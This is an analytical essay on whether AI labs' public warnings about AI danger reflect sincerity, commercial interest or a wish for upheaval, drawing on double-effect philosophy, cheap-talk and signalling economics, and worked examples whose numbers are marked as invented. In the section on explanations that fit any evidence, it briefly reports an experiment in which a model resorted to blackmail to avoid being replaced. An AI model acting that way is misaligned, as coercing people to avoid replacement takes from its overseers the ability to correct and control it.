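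Most technology executives tend to play down the danger of AI. Garrison Lovely reviewed their public statements in late 2024 for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech firm who had said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Lovely also repeats a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Lovely argues that more of these executives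 would be spreading fear of AI if it helped the industry.

This is a good answer to anyone who alleges a conspiracy by the whole industry, but it is weaker against the charge that applies to only two or three labs. Huang's Nvidia sells chips and Bezos's Amazon sells computing to many customers, so neither needs investors to believe in superintelligence as much as a young company with huge costs and only its models to sell. Meta, which owns Facebook, is a better comparison, because it builds its own advanced models and could have copied the warnings if they reliably helped to sell models. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation, perhaps on behalf of Big Tech. The insiders evidently think the warnings are bad for the industry's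 business, or at least for their own companies.

If developers issued warnings to raise money, the warnings should cluster around funding rounds, and critics point out that they sometimes do. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and calls the essay a pitch deck. Defenders reply that Anthropic was also raising money in October 2024, when Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how well things might go. Neither example proves much, because a company that raises money this often will have a funding round close to almost anything it publishes. Investors had also very probably begun negotiating the $30 billion before they read the essay. To find a pattern, someone would have to compare the dates of all the warnings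 with the dates of all the rounds.

### Distraction from present harm

Talk of a future catastrophe might also crowd out complaints about harm AI is doing now. Scientific American published an early version of this argument, with a plea to the public and regulators not to "fall for this maneuver".

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, uses the European Union's AI Act as an example. In early 2023, while officials were negotiating the Act, politicians were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and false information. That March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that the lab heads had signed in May, and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary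 rules. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they agreed on this in a secret meeting.

The order of events suggests that the warning weakened the Act, but does not show that it did. A politician who believed that AI might cause extinction would have had a reason to make the rules stricter.

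Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever the executives believe, warning of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing the damage AI already does. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

Her argument assumes that attention is scarce, so that people who worry about extinction will worry less about a data centre's water use. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that a person can worry about several risks at once. Experiments would have to settle whether people do, but the September warnings did not clearly reduce the pressure on AI companies. Thompson reports that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules after Coxon resigned. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I.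 Industry will never rein itself in*, does not believe that superintelligence will kill anyone, yet he encourages readers to use the warnings as another argument against building data centres. The labs also keep predicting mass unemployment, which a company trying to distract people from everyday harms would do better to leave out.

### Recruitment

Many people with the skills to build advanced AI are afraid of it, and a lab that shares their fear may find it easier to hire them. Thompson reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, rejoined it in September 2026. Goedecke quotes him as saying he did so because of a meaningful risk that rapid progress would soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

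Fear of AI also brought founders and money to the labs. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile Torres describes the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky founded in 2006 with engineer Ray Kurzweil and investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before co-founding DeepMind, and Hassabis then asked Thiel for money and got $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind. He later led the $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started. Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

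Lovely answers that if AI companies ever needed fear to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do. That seems right about most engineers, who will come for the money and interesting work anyway, but it may not be right about people like Coxon and Christiano. The recruitment argument has a different weakness, since the warnings only attract people who believe them. A lab that hires many believers ends up with staff who mean what the company publishes, so its warnings tend to become sincere even if they did not start that way. Believers are also risky employees for a cynical company, as Coxon's resignation showed.

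### Whether it would be a good plot

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, thinks the hype, distraction and capture stories are all "clearly false". He gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026): experts with no stake in a lab are just as worried, the lab leaders were worried before they had companies, and if these were corporate plots, they would be "incredibly dumb".

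The events of September 2026 support him on the last point. AI shares fell during the warnings, as Lennard acknowledges, and the politicians were asking for more regulation. A company about to sell shares to the public would not normally announce in such a month that it had no plan for controlling its product.

But Serazio and Seymour describe people who mean what they say and also benefit from saying it, and Kayser-Bril describes executives who found something that works by accident. These better critics do not allege a plot, so their accounts are compatible with Alexander's evidence that the fear is old and widespread. For example, a founder may have believed in the danger since 2013 and still let a communications department decide when to publish an essay about it.

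### Industries that denied harm

Companies with dangerous products have usually played the danger down. Kayser-Bril describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of several American cigarette companies discussed how to respond to the scientific findings on smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and they used the phrase "more research is needed" to hold off regulation. He adds that the nuclear industry always minimised either the risk of an accident or its likely size. A reader commenting on Newport's *Dear AI Companies* cited fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them.

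Unlike tobacco companies, AI labs publicize the dangers of their products. Businesses don't ordinarily protect themselves this way, but it doesn't prove that the labs are honest, because the warnings may also help sell the product. A tobacco company had nothing to gain by admitting that cigarettes cause cancer, since the danger did not make cigarettes any better. With AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one that customers want. For example, a model that finds security holes can be used to attack a bank or to protect it.

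Nuclear power seems a closer match because, as with AI, its danger and usefulness have the same source. But its customers were buying electricity, which is the same whichever power station it comes from, so a more fearsome reactor would not have made it more attractive. The nuclear case therefore shows that a frightening technology can do without frightening publicity, but not that such publicity would fail for a company whose product is intelligence.

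Tobacco companies also faced evidence about people who were already ill. The labs' gravest warnings concern events that have not happened, and nobody can sue over those. Testing whether AI companies behave like tobacco companies would require looking at how they respond to harm that has already occurred. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as earlier industries did to sell their products. Kayser-Bril gives an example from technology companies, though not the labs that issue the warnings. When Meta and YouTube were accused in March 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak. A company could deny present harm and advertise future harm without inconsistency, since both would serve its interests.

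### The case for building what one fears

Newport compares Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* to an imagined glossy report from Ford, announcing that its popular F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Ford's claim would be absurd because it could prevent the fires by no longer making the truck. Someone at a lab who believes the warnings thinks her position is different, because if her lab stopped, another company would build the same thing and she would still face the danger.

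Goedecke, who has spent years on the fringes of the AI safety world, explains how a person gets from there to working at a lab. In his account, somebody is going to build superintelligence, because nobody can shut down every data centre, and it matters who does so first. On one popular theory, an AI that learns to improve itself will pull so far ahead that its makers can stop everyone else, and so "There are no draws in the AI race." An AI strong enough to end humanity would also be strong enough to save it, and many researchers think humanity will not survive in the long run without such help. A researcher who believes all this, and who trusts her own lab to align its AI, will conclude that she should help the lab build superintelligence quickly.

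The most doubtful part of the argument is the theory that the first lab wins everything, but a milder version works without it. A careful lab at the front of the field can study the strongest models and show rivals how to make theirs safer. Its call for a slowdown may also carry more weight than the same call from someone who would lose nothing from one.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a developer believes that if she stays out, her rivals will build superintelligence with a 20% chance of disaster. If she joins, she has one chance in four of getting there first, and she thinks her own more careful methods would bring the chance of disaster down to 8%. Her estimate if she joins is

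(¼ × 8%) + (¾ × 20%) = 2% + 15% = 17%.

Joining lowers the risk by three percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 240 million lives on average, not counting any benefits of AI. She can believe there is a 17% chance that AI will kill everyone and still feel that she ought to join.

Now suppose that joining also speeds up the race. Her rivals see a new competitor and cut short their safety work, and she has to do the same to keep up. If the haste adds five points to everyone's risk, her estimate becomes

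(¼ × 13%) + (¾ × 25%) = 3.25% + 18.75% = 22%.

She should have stayed out. Her arrival does more harm than her caution prevents if it raises everyone's risk by more than three percentage points. That threshold is her one-in-four chance of winning multiplied by the 12-point gap between her rivals' risk (20%) and her own (8%).

The premise that someone else will build it matters just as much. Suppose joining would not speed up the race, but staying out and campaigning would give her a one-in-five chance of getting governments to halt it. Her estimate for staying out is then ⅘ × 20% = 16%, lower than the 17% for joining. To justify joining, she would have to show that she could campaign nearly as well from inside.

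No one has measured how much the cautious labs have sped up the race, but Torres argues in the Salon article that people who fear AGI have done more to accelerate it than the accelerationists have, and that without them there would probably be no race. Musk, for example, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company four months later. A reader replying to Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* blamed OpenAI's ChatGPT for drawing in billions from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The same reader reported that a professor at Peking University had just urged China to go all-in to beat the United States to AGI.

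Torres may exaggerate, since large technology companies and governments had their own reasons to want powerful AI. The effect of adding a lab has also changed. DeepMind entered a nearly empty field in 2010 and may have done a great deal to start the race, whereas a new lab today would be one of many. Anthropic and OpenAI now face the decision of whether to leave. Staying could be right even if joining was wrong, because leaving would not undo the haste they have already caused and, as the New Republic writer points out, their employees would go to competitors.

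### Whether the belief excuses the conduct

Newport does not accept that a lab can be in this position, and he calls the companies' conduct monstrous whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, he writes, the "only morally-valid response" is to stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of their shareholders.

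The choice is less stark than Newport makes it. The developer in the example believes the warnings but also thinks that stopping would make disaster more likely, and Newport gives no reason to think she is mistaken. He could reply that some acts are wrong even when they lower the total risk. Most people think a doctor may not kill one patient to save five, and one might similarly say that nobody may build a machine with a 17% chance of killing everyone, whatever competitors are doing. That is a serious position, but it needs an argument, and Newport does not give one in his essay.

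Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, comes closer to supplying one. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström compares this with Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5, which was still to come when he wrote, though the driver at least asked his passengers. He admits that the benefits of AI are far larger than five minutes saved, that nobody knows the probability of disaster, and that eight billion lives are at stake.

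A small risk also adds up when companies take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Häggström thinks the present risk is well into double digits, and that developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything.

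The reasons he suggests for the labs carrying on include the belief that someone else will do it if they don't, a macho confidence that they can handle it, and ordinary market pressure. He doesn't think these excuse the labs, because "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it". He likens a lab that reasons this way to a player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

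The developer in the example would reply that she did not create the risk, and that the people exposed to it should be glad she is reducing it. They might be glad if they agreed with her numbers, but the 8% is her own estimate of her carefulness, and they had no say in who should make that estimate. Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not demand that every person on Earth consent, since that would give each of them a veto over any large project.

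Torres is less sympathetic to this reasoning. In the Salon article, Torres borrows Noam Chomsky's remark that one easy way to reduce terrorism is to stop participating in it, and compares the labs to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. This criticism is stronger if the labs' participation speeds up the race than if the catastrophe would happen without them.

All three objections are about whether the conduct is justified, and even a sincere person can act without justification. Häggström's case even depends on sincerity. He argues that Altman and Amodei must be aware of the danger, since they have talked about it so much, and someone who knowingly takes a risk is more to blame than someone who hasn't noticed it.

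Some critics treat unjustified conduct as proof of insincerity, but these are separate questions. The New Republic writer lists remedies that Amodei supports, including transparency laws, safety research and progressive taxes, and concludes that someone who genuinely believed AI might be a year or two from destabilising civilisation would not respond this way. Thompson notices the same gap between stated belief and action. In July 2026 Amodei and Pachocki were among more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun human control, and most of the signatories, he says, then went back to work. The gap is real, but it doesn't prove insincerity, since people who sincerely believe that cigarettes will kill them still smoke. Amodei may also have limited his proposals in January to what he thought governments would accept, and by September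 he was asking for a slowdown.

### Motivated reasoning

People's interests can shape what they sincerely believe. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, a person who wants something to be true accepts evidence for it more readily than evidence against it, usually without noticing. They end up with a belief they would hold less firmly, or not at all, if they had no stake in it.

Karpf thinks this is what has happened at the labs. He accepts that the people there believe their warnings, but adds that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He thinks each lab leader has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company getting there first. He blames a culture in which people think they are more gifted and rational than everyone else, and he expects them to drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. He offers no test of this interpretation.

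The history of the labs gives him some support. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and later to xAI. Each time, people worried about a dangerous race decided that the safest thing was to join it with a company of their own.

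If four labs each put their own risk of disaster at 8% and every other lab's at 20%, at least some of those estimates must be wrong. If all four are as careful as they think, their rivals' risk is also 8%, and no lab makes the world safer by joining them. The same is true if the risk is 20% at all four. Even if everyone made the estimates in good faith, the errors support each founder's decision to keep the company.

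Motivated reasoning probably explains little of the labs' fear, which is unpleasant and shared by many people with nothing to gain from it. It is much more likely to explain the beliefs that turn this fear into a reason to build AI: that a rival will certainly build it otherwise, that one's own lab is the careful one, and that its participation does not speed up development much. A listener can therefore take a lab's alarm seriously while giving little weight to its view that it must keep building.

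An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that they had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. This is useful evidence against deliberate deception, although it comes from an unnamed insider. It does little to rule out self-deception, because people who have persuaded themselves will say the same thing in private as in public.

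Even without self-deception, the labs would end up full of people who think that building is the right response to the danger. Those who share the fear but draw the opposite conclusion turn down the job or, like Coxon, resign.

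## How intention and sincerity can be tested from outside

The upheaval reading is about what lab leaders aim at, while the commercial and sincere readings differ mainly over whether those leaders' beliefs explain their warnings. Outsiders cannot directly observe what the leaders aim at or why they warn. But philosophers have worked out how to tell a harm someone aims at from one they only expect, and economists have worked out when to believe a person who has something to gain. Both methods depend on what people do, or would do, when circumstances change.

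### The two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman described two pilots in a 1987 book, and Di Nucci quotes the passage in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrify the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and he knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this a great deal and has decided that destroying the plant is worth it.

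Both pilots expect the deaths, but only Terror Bomber needs them. If the children left the night before the raid and both pilots heard about it, Strategic Bomber would be relieved and would fly as planned. Terror Bomber would have no reason to go, and might look for another school to bomb. On the upheaval reading, the labs are like Terror Bomber, because they need mass unemployment or some other disaster to bring about a new society. On the other two readings, they are closer to Strategic Bomber, if they expect harm at all.

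A bombing raid alone may not show whether the pilot wants to destroy a civilian target or merely expects to. McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) discusses a case in which two pilots bomb the same military building beside a children's hospital. The terror bomber chooses the building only because hitting it makes an explosion large enough to destroy the hospital. Both pilots make the same movements, with the same immediate effects. A lab launching a product that replaces office workers would likewise look the same whether it wanted the layoffs or merely expected them. Orders can be better evidence of intention than damage is. Di Nucci recounts that in June 1940 the British authorities still forbade indiscriminate bombing, and that crews were later instructed to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories.

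The word "intend" has several senses. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and acting with a further intention. Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, although their deaths are no part of his plan. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the law also treats an extremely likely side effect as intended, so a man who blows up a plane for the insurance money intends to murder everyone aboard. By that standard, a lab that was practically certain of causing mass unemployment would intend it, however much it regretted the result. The upheaval reading requires more than near-certainty, because it claims that the lab acts in order to cause the harm.

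Philosophers disagree about how much this matters morally. McMahan reports that most had come to doubt that a person's intention affects whether his act is permissible. Bratman himself was interested in the psychology, as a longer extract in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* shows. One can use his distinction to find out what the labs want without deciding how guilty it makes them.

Bratman adds that the two pilots may differ only in the options open to them. Strategic Bomber might bomb the school too if that were the only way to weaken the enemy. Di Nucci argues further that nothing in the story rules out Strategic Bomber killing children if he came to believe it would help win the war. A lab leader's beliefs about cause and effect are therefore important evidence. A founder who thinks mass unemployment would only produce misery has no reason to want it, while one who has never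 considered what it might achieve does not want it today but could change his mind.

### Whether a lab would accept cheap protection

The evacuated school is an example of what philosophers call the Counterfactual Test. *Intention and Genocide* (Kamm, 2025) sets out this test for identifying genocidal intent. The test is to imagine that the act would no longer cause the harm, with everything else the same. If the person then has some reason not to act, or to switch to another act that does cause the harm, he intended the harm. If his reasons stay the same, he only foresaw it.

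Outsiders can watch how a lab responds to measures that governments or labs could adopt to reduce the harm from AI. A useful test is a measure that would prevent much of the harm, cost the lab almost nothing and leave its models and revenue intact. Examples include publicly funded retraining for laid-off workers and perhaps software that stops AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems. A lab that only foresees the harm should welcome such a measure, as Strategic Bomber would welcome the evacuation, while a lab that wants upheaval should resist it or at least hope that it fails.

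The price of a protective measure affects what a lab's response to it shows about the lab's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A lab seeking upheaval would turn down protection even if it were free. A purely commercial lab would accept free protection, and would pay for more only while the goodwill it earned was worth the cost. A lab that feared the harm itself would pay beyond that point. Resistance to an expensive measure is therefore poor evidence of a wish for upheaval, because a purely commercial lab would resist it too.

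A universal basic income is a poor test of whether a founder wants upheaval. It would soften mass unemployment, but it is also part of the new society that some people hope for, so a founder who wanted that society might support it with or without a crisis. Retraining and temporary wage support are better tests because they relieve the harm while leaving the old order in place.

Kamm warns that a person who would go ahead even if the harm were impossible may still want the harm. A lab could want both upheaval and money, and keep building for the money alone. She suggests looking at a series of decisions. An army shows that it wants to destroy an ethnic group if it repeatedly rejects plans that are unlikely to do so in favour of plans that are likely to, but are no more useful militarily. The equivalent for a lab would be regularly choosing the more disruptive of two equally profitable launches.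 Meeting records could also help, because they may show that someone counted the absence of harm against a plan that the company still adopted.

The test can also indicate an intention where there is none. Kamm imagines pilots who bomb a military facility only because the townspeople, grieving for their dead, will be slow to rebuild it. The raid would be pointless without the deaths, but they are a condition of the plan, not its aim. To check this, she considers whether the pilots would do anything more to make sure the civilians died, even if it were easy, safe and undetectable. Job loss may be a condition of this kind for an AI lab. If companies buy a model only because it lets them cut staff, a lab that expected no layoffs would expect no sales and have no reason to build it. But if customers paid for the model and kept all their staff, a lab that wanted upheaval would still try to get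 people dismissed, while a commercial lab would be unlikely to.

Kamm distinguishes intention from motive. Someone can intend a death out of hatred or out of kindness, so a lab could intend upheaval with good motives. She adds that hatred can make a person careless about harm he does not intend. Indifference presumably can too, and Newport's charge that the labs are reckless is close to this.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) guarantee the outcome instead of removing it. Their definition, devised for AI systems, says that an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money.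 If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

Lab leaders commonly say that if they did not build powerful AI, somebody else would. A founder who believed that and wanted only upheaval would not need to build it himself, because the upheaval would come without him. If he builds it anyway, he must want something else as well, such as to make money, to bring the upheaval sooner or to have a say in what comes afterwards. Upheaval could still be among his aims, but it would not explain on its own why he runs a lab.

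An action usually has several effects at once. Someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets coffee and becomes slightly poorer, but intends only to get the coffee. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) uses the term "confounding effects" for what makes inferences from effects to intentions fail, and proposes controlling for some of an action's effects to identify the intended ones. A successful AI model brings its maker money, influence and fame, and also disrupts society, so its success does not show which of these the maker wanted. Cases where these effects do not occur together are far more useful, such as when the maker could avoid a disruption without losing anything or would lose money by causing one.

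### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company that doesn't know but has both a demanding job and an undemanding one. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing.

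Most speakers fall between these cases and want to exaggerate a little. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a speaker can convey a rough category but not an exact figure, and that talk can be more informative when the speaker and listener want more similar things.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the danger of a new model lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the lab always wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Nobody can trust an exact figure from this lab, because if the danger were 0.2 it would report 0.3. But two vague messages can work. Let the lab say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Listeners who understand this take "low" to mean 0.15 on average, and "high" to mean 0.65. If the true figure is 0.2, the lab would like them to believe 0.3,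 and it says "low" because 0.15 is nearer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. At exactly 0.3 it would like them to believe 0.4, which lies halfway between the two, so it has no preference. If *b* stands for the amount of exaggeration the lab wants, the dividing line falls at

½ − 2*b*.

When *b* reaches ¼ the line falls to zero, and even the vague messages become worthless.

Farrell and Rabin think sensible listeners start with the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A listener who suspects the labs of modest exaggeration could reasonably believe that their models are dangerous but ignore the percentages. One who thinks the labs would say the same thing whatever the truth should ignore both the warning and the percentages. A lab worried about regulation also has reason to understate the danger.

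The labs' most discussed behaviour, warning of danger while continuing to build, does little to show which reading is right. Economists call it pooling when different types of people all act alike, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat meaningless talk as the equivalent. The commercial and sincere readings both explain this behaviour. The upheaval reading can too, because a lab that wanted upheaval would have to build, and might warn people so that they turned to it for leadership when the crisis came. The AI researcher David Krueger described something like the sincere reading, with a little of the commercial one, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee published by openparliament.ca. He said chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but he thought them "desperate" for someone to defuse a race towards something that scares them.

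### Costly signals

Actions can distinguish people who say the same things. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell which are which. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying would leave a less productive applicant with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 she gets without it. It would leave a more productive applicant with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies. The employer can then infer her ability from her education, even if it taught her nothing useful.

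Expense alone does not make an act evidence of sincerity. Spence points out that if education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice about how much to get. A lab that holds back a finished model for six months loses sales whatever its motives. A frightened lab gets some safety in return, which a purely commercial lab does not value for its own sake. But if the commercial lab might get as much back in publicity for a machine too powerful to sell, the delay reveals very little about motive. Judging whether a sacrifice shows sincerity therefore requires working out what an insincere lab would have gained by making it.

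CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also counts a public commitment as a costly signal if going back on it would harm the speaker's political standing, reputation or finances. It distinguishes costs that a company bears at the start, such as building test facilities, from costs that continue, such as letting others verify what it is doing. By this standard, Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so is a weak signal, because it requires almost no sacrifice until the rivals agree. Ongoing inspections would be a stronger signal, because the company would have to keep paying for them after news coverage had ended.

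Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from indices, such as age, which they cannot alter. What a founder wrote before he had a company to promote is close to an index, because he cannot change it now. Spence also notes that people who expect to keep returning to a market have reason to build a reputation for accuracy. The labs have this reason too, because they issue forecasts every few months and will look foolish if the events they predict don't happen.

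Giving up a well-paid job, as Coxon did, is a costly signal. It is good evidence that the person who resigns is afraid, but much weaker evidence about the executives who stay.

### An example with invented probabilities

An observation favours one explanation over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly it does so. To update the probability of each explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies its starting probability by the probability of the observation under that explanation, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 100%.

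The numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts by giving each of the three readings a probability of one third. She hears that a lab softened its job-loss forecasts before a share sale, and then that its founder had voiced the same fears before owning a company. She thinks the lab would be most likely to soften its forecasts if its motives were commercial, and the founder would be most likely to have voiced those fears early if the motives were sincere.

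| | Upheaval | Commercial | Sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability of softened forecasts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Belief after the first observation | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Probability of early fear | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Belief after both observations | 11% | 22% | 67% |

The sincere reading ends up well ahead, but a critic could object that 0.1 is too low a probability for a commercially minded founder voicing the fear early. He might argue that such a founder would quite probably have done so, because people with grand ambitions often talk about the fate of humanity long before they have anything to sell. Raising the 0.1 to 0.4 changes the result to 7% for upheaval, 53% for commercial and 40% for sincere. The commercial reading overtakes the sincere one once this probability passes 0.3.

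The result also depends on the starting probabilities. With the original figures, someone who began at 10% for upheaval, 70% for commercial and 20% for sincere would finish at 4%, 52% and 44%. The method also assumes that the two observations are independent under each reading. If one habit, such as telling each audience what it likes to hear, explained both, she would be counting the same evidence twice. And if she gave "warns and keeps building" a probability of 0.9 on every reading, learning of it would not change her probabilities.

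The calculation does not show what the labs want, but it does show that she and the critic disagree about how often founders with commercial motives predict disaster before they have a product. They could look at other industries to find out.

### What each reading predicts

The table applies the same reasoning to five kinds of evidence. The entries describe tendencies, and a lab could depart from any of them for other reasons.

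| Evidence | Upheaval reading | Commercial reading | Sincere reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Leaders describe the harm as useful, or its absence as a drawback | Leaders discuss warnings as publicity and privately give lower estimates of the danger | Leaders express the same fears as in public and argue about whether to build |
| Releases | The lab picks the more disruptive of two equally profitable options | The lab releases when it pays, and delays when delay sells or avoids liability | The lab delays or restricts models at a real loss, unless it fears falling behind |
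| Lobbying | The lab opposes limits on the harm even when they cost it nothing | The lab backs rules that hurt rivals more and fights rules that cut profits | The lab backs rules that bind itself, including some expensive ones |
| Cushioning measures | The lab resists or delays relief that would calm people down | The lab supports relief if others pay | The lab supports relief and offers to bear part of the cost |
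| Reactions to accidents | The lab lets the damage spread or uses it to press for a new order | The lab limits its liability and publicises whatever makes the model look capable | The lab discloses embarrassing details, fixes the cause and slows down |

The commercial and sincere columns differ mainly where safety costs money, so cases where caution is also profitable do little to distinguish them. The upheaval column differs most clearly where safety is free. Private records would be the best evidence for all three readings, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit. A lab with a secret plan would also know which measures it had to support in public. That is why Kamm requires the further act in her test to be undetectable, and why the test is hard to carry out.

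### Mixed motives and many minds

A person can act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. If she got only one of these benefits, she would keep the money. Under their refined definition, she intends all three benefits but not the newsletter that comes with the donation. If a lab's warning is like her donation, it is a mistake to look for a single real motive. The percentages in the worked example have the same weakness, since using Bayes' rule this way assumes that only one reading is true, when two can be true together. At best, the percentages can indicate which motive matters most.

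A company's motives are even harder to identify, because colleagues can support the same decision for different reasons. It helps to find out who had the power to decide and what happened when departments disagreed. If a lab delays a release only when its lawyers agree with the safety team, it is acting commercially, regardless of how its researchers feel.

Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the aims of people who make mistakes. Ward and colleagues show that their test of behaviour matches an agent's inner aims if the agent chooses the best option however circumstances change, but executives don't always do that. An executive who rejects a cheap safeguard may have misunderstood it or been too busy to read the proposal. These tests can't detect self-deception either, since someone whose interests have shaped his beliefs will make sacrifices for those beliefs as readily as anyone else.

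Observers' feelings also bias their judgments of intention. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on double effect. A reader who is already angry with the labs will tend to think they planned a harm even when they only disregarded it.

### Explanations that fit any evidence

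In one of Anthropic's best-known experiments, a model in an invented office scenario resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. A member of the company's alignment team later said that the point was to show policymakers results that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A critic can take this as an admission that the lab manufactures fear. A defender can reply that anyone who believed in a danger would look for a vivid way to explain it. The remark fits both interpretations, so it is weak evidence for either.

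A claim about a lab's motives can't be tested if every possible observation is taken to confirm it. A cynic might say that a lab supports regulation to crush its competitors, or opposes it to protect its profits. But supporting a rule and not supporting it can't both be strong evidence of a commercial motive. If a commercially motivated lab has a 70% chance of supporting a given rule, it has a 30% chance of not supporting it. So if support makes a commercial motive more likely, lack of support must make it less likely.

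Defenders of the labs can make the same mistake by crediting a delayed release to caution and a hasty one to the need to keep a careful lab at the front of the field. People on both sides would do better to write down, before a lab acts, what would change their minds.

### Motives and the danger itself

Even knowing developers' motives completely would not settle whether AI is dangerous. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book arguing for a halt to the race to superintelligence, makes this point against the labs' critics. One has to study the machines themselves to learn whether people could control one smarter than they are.

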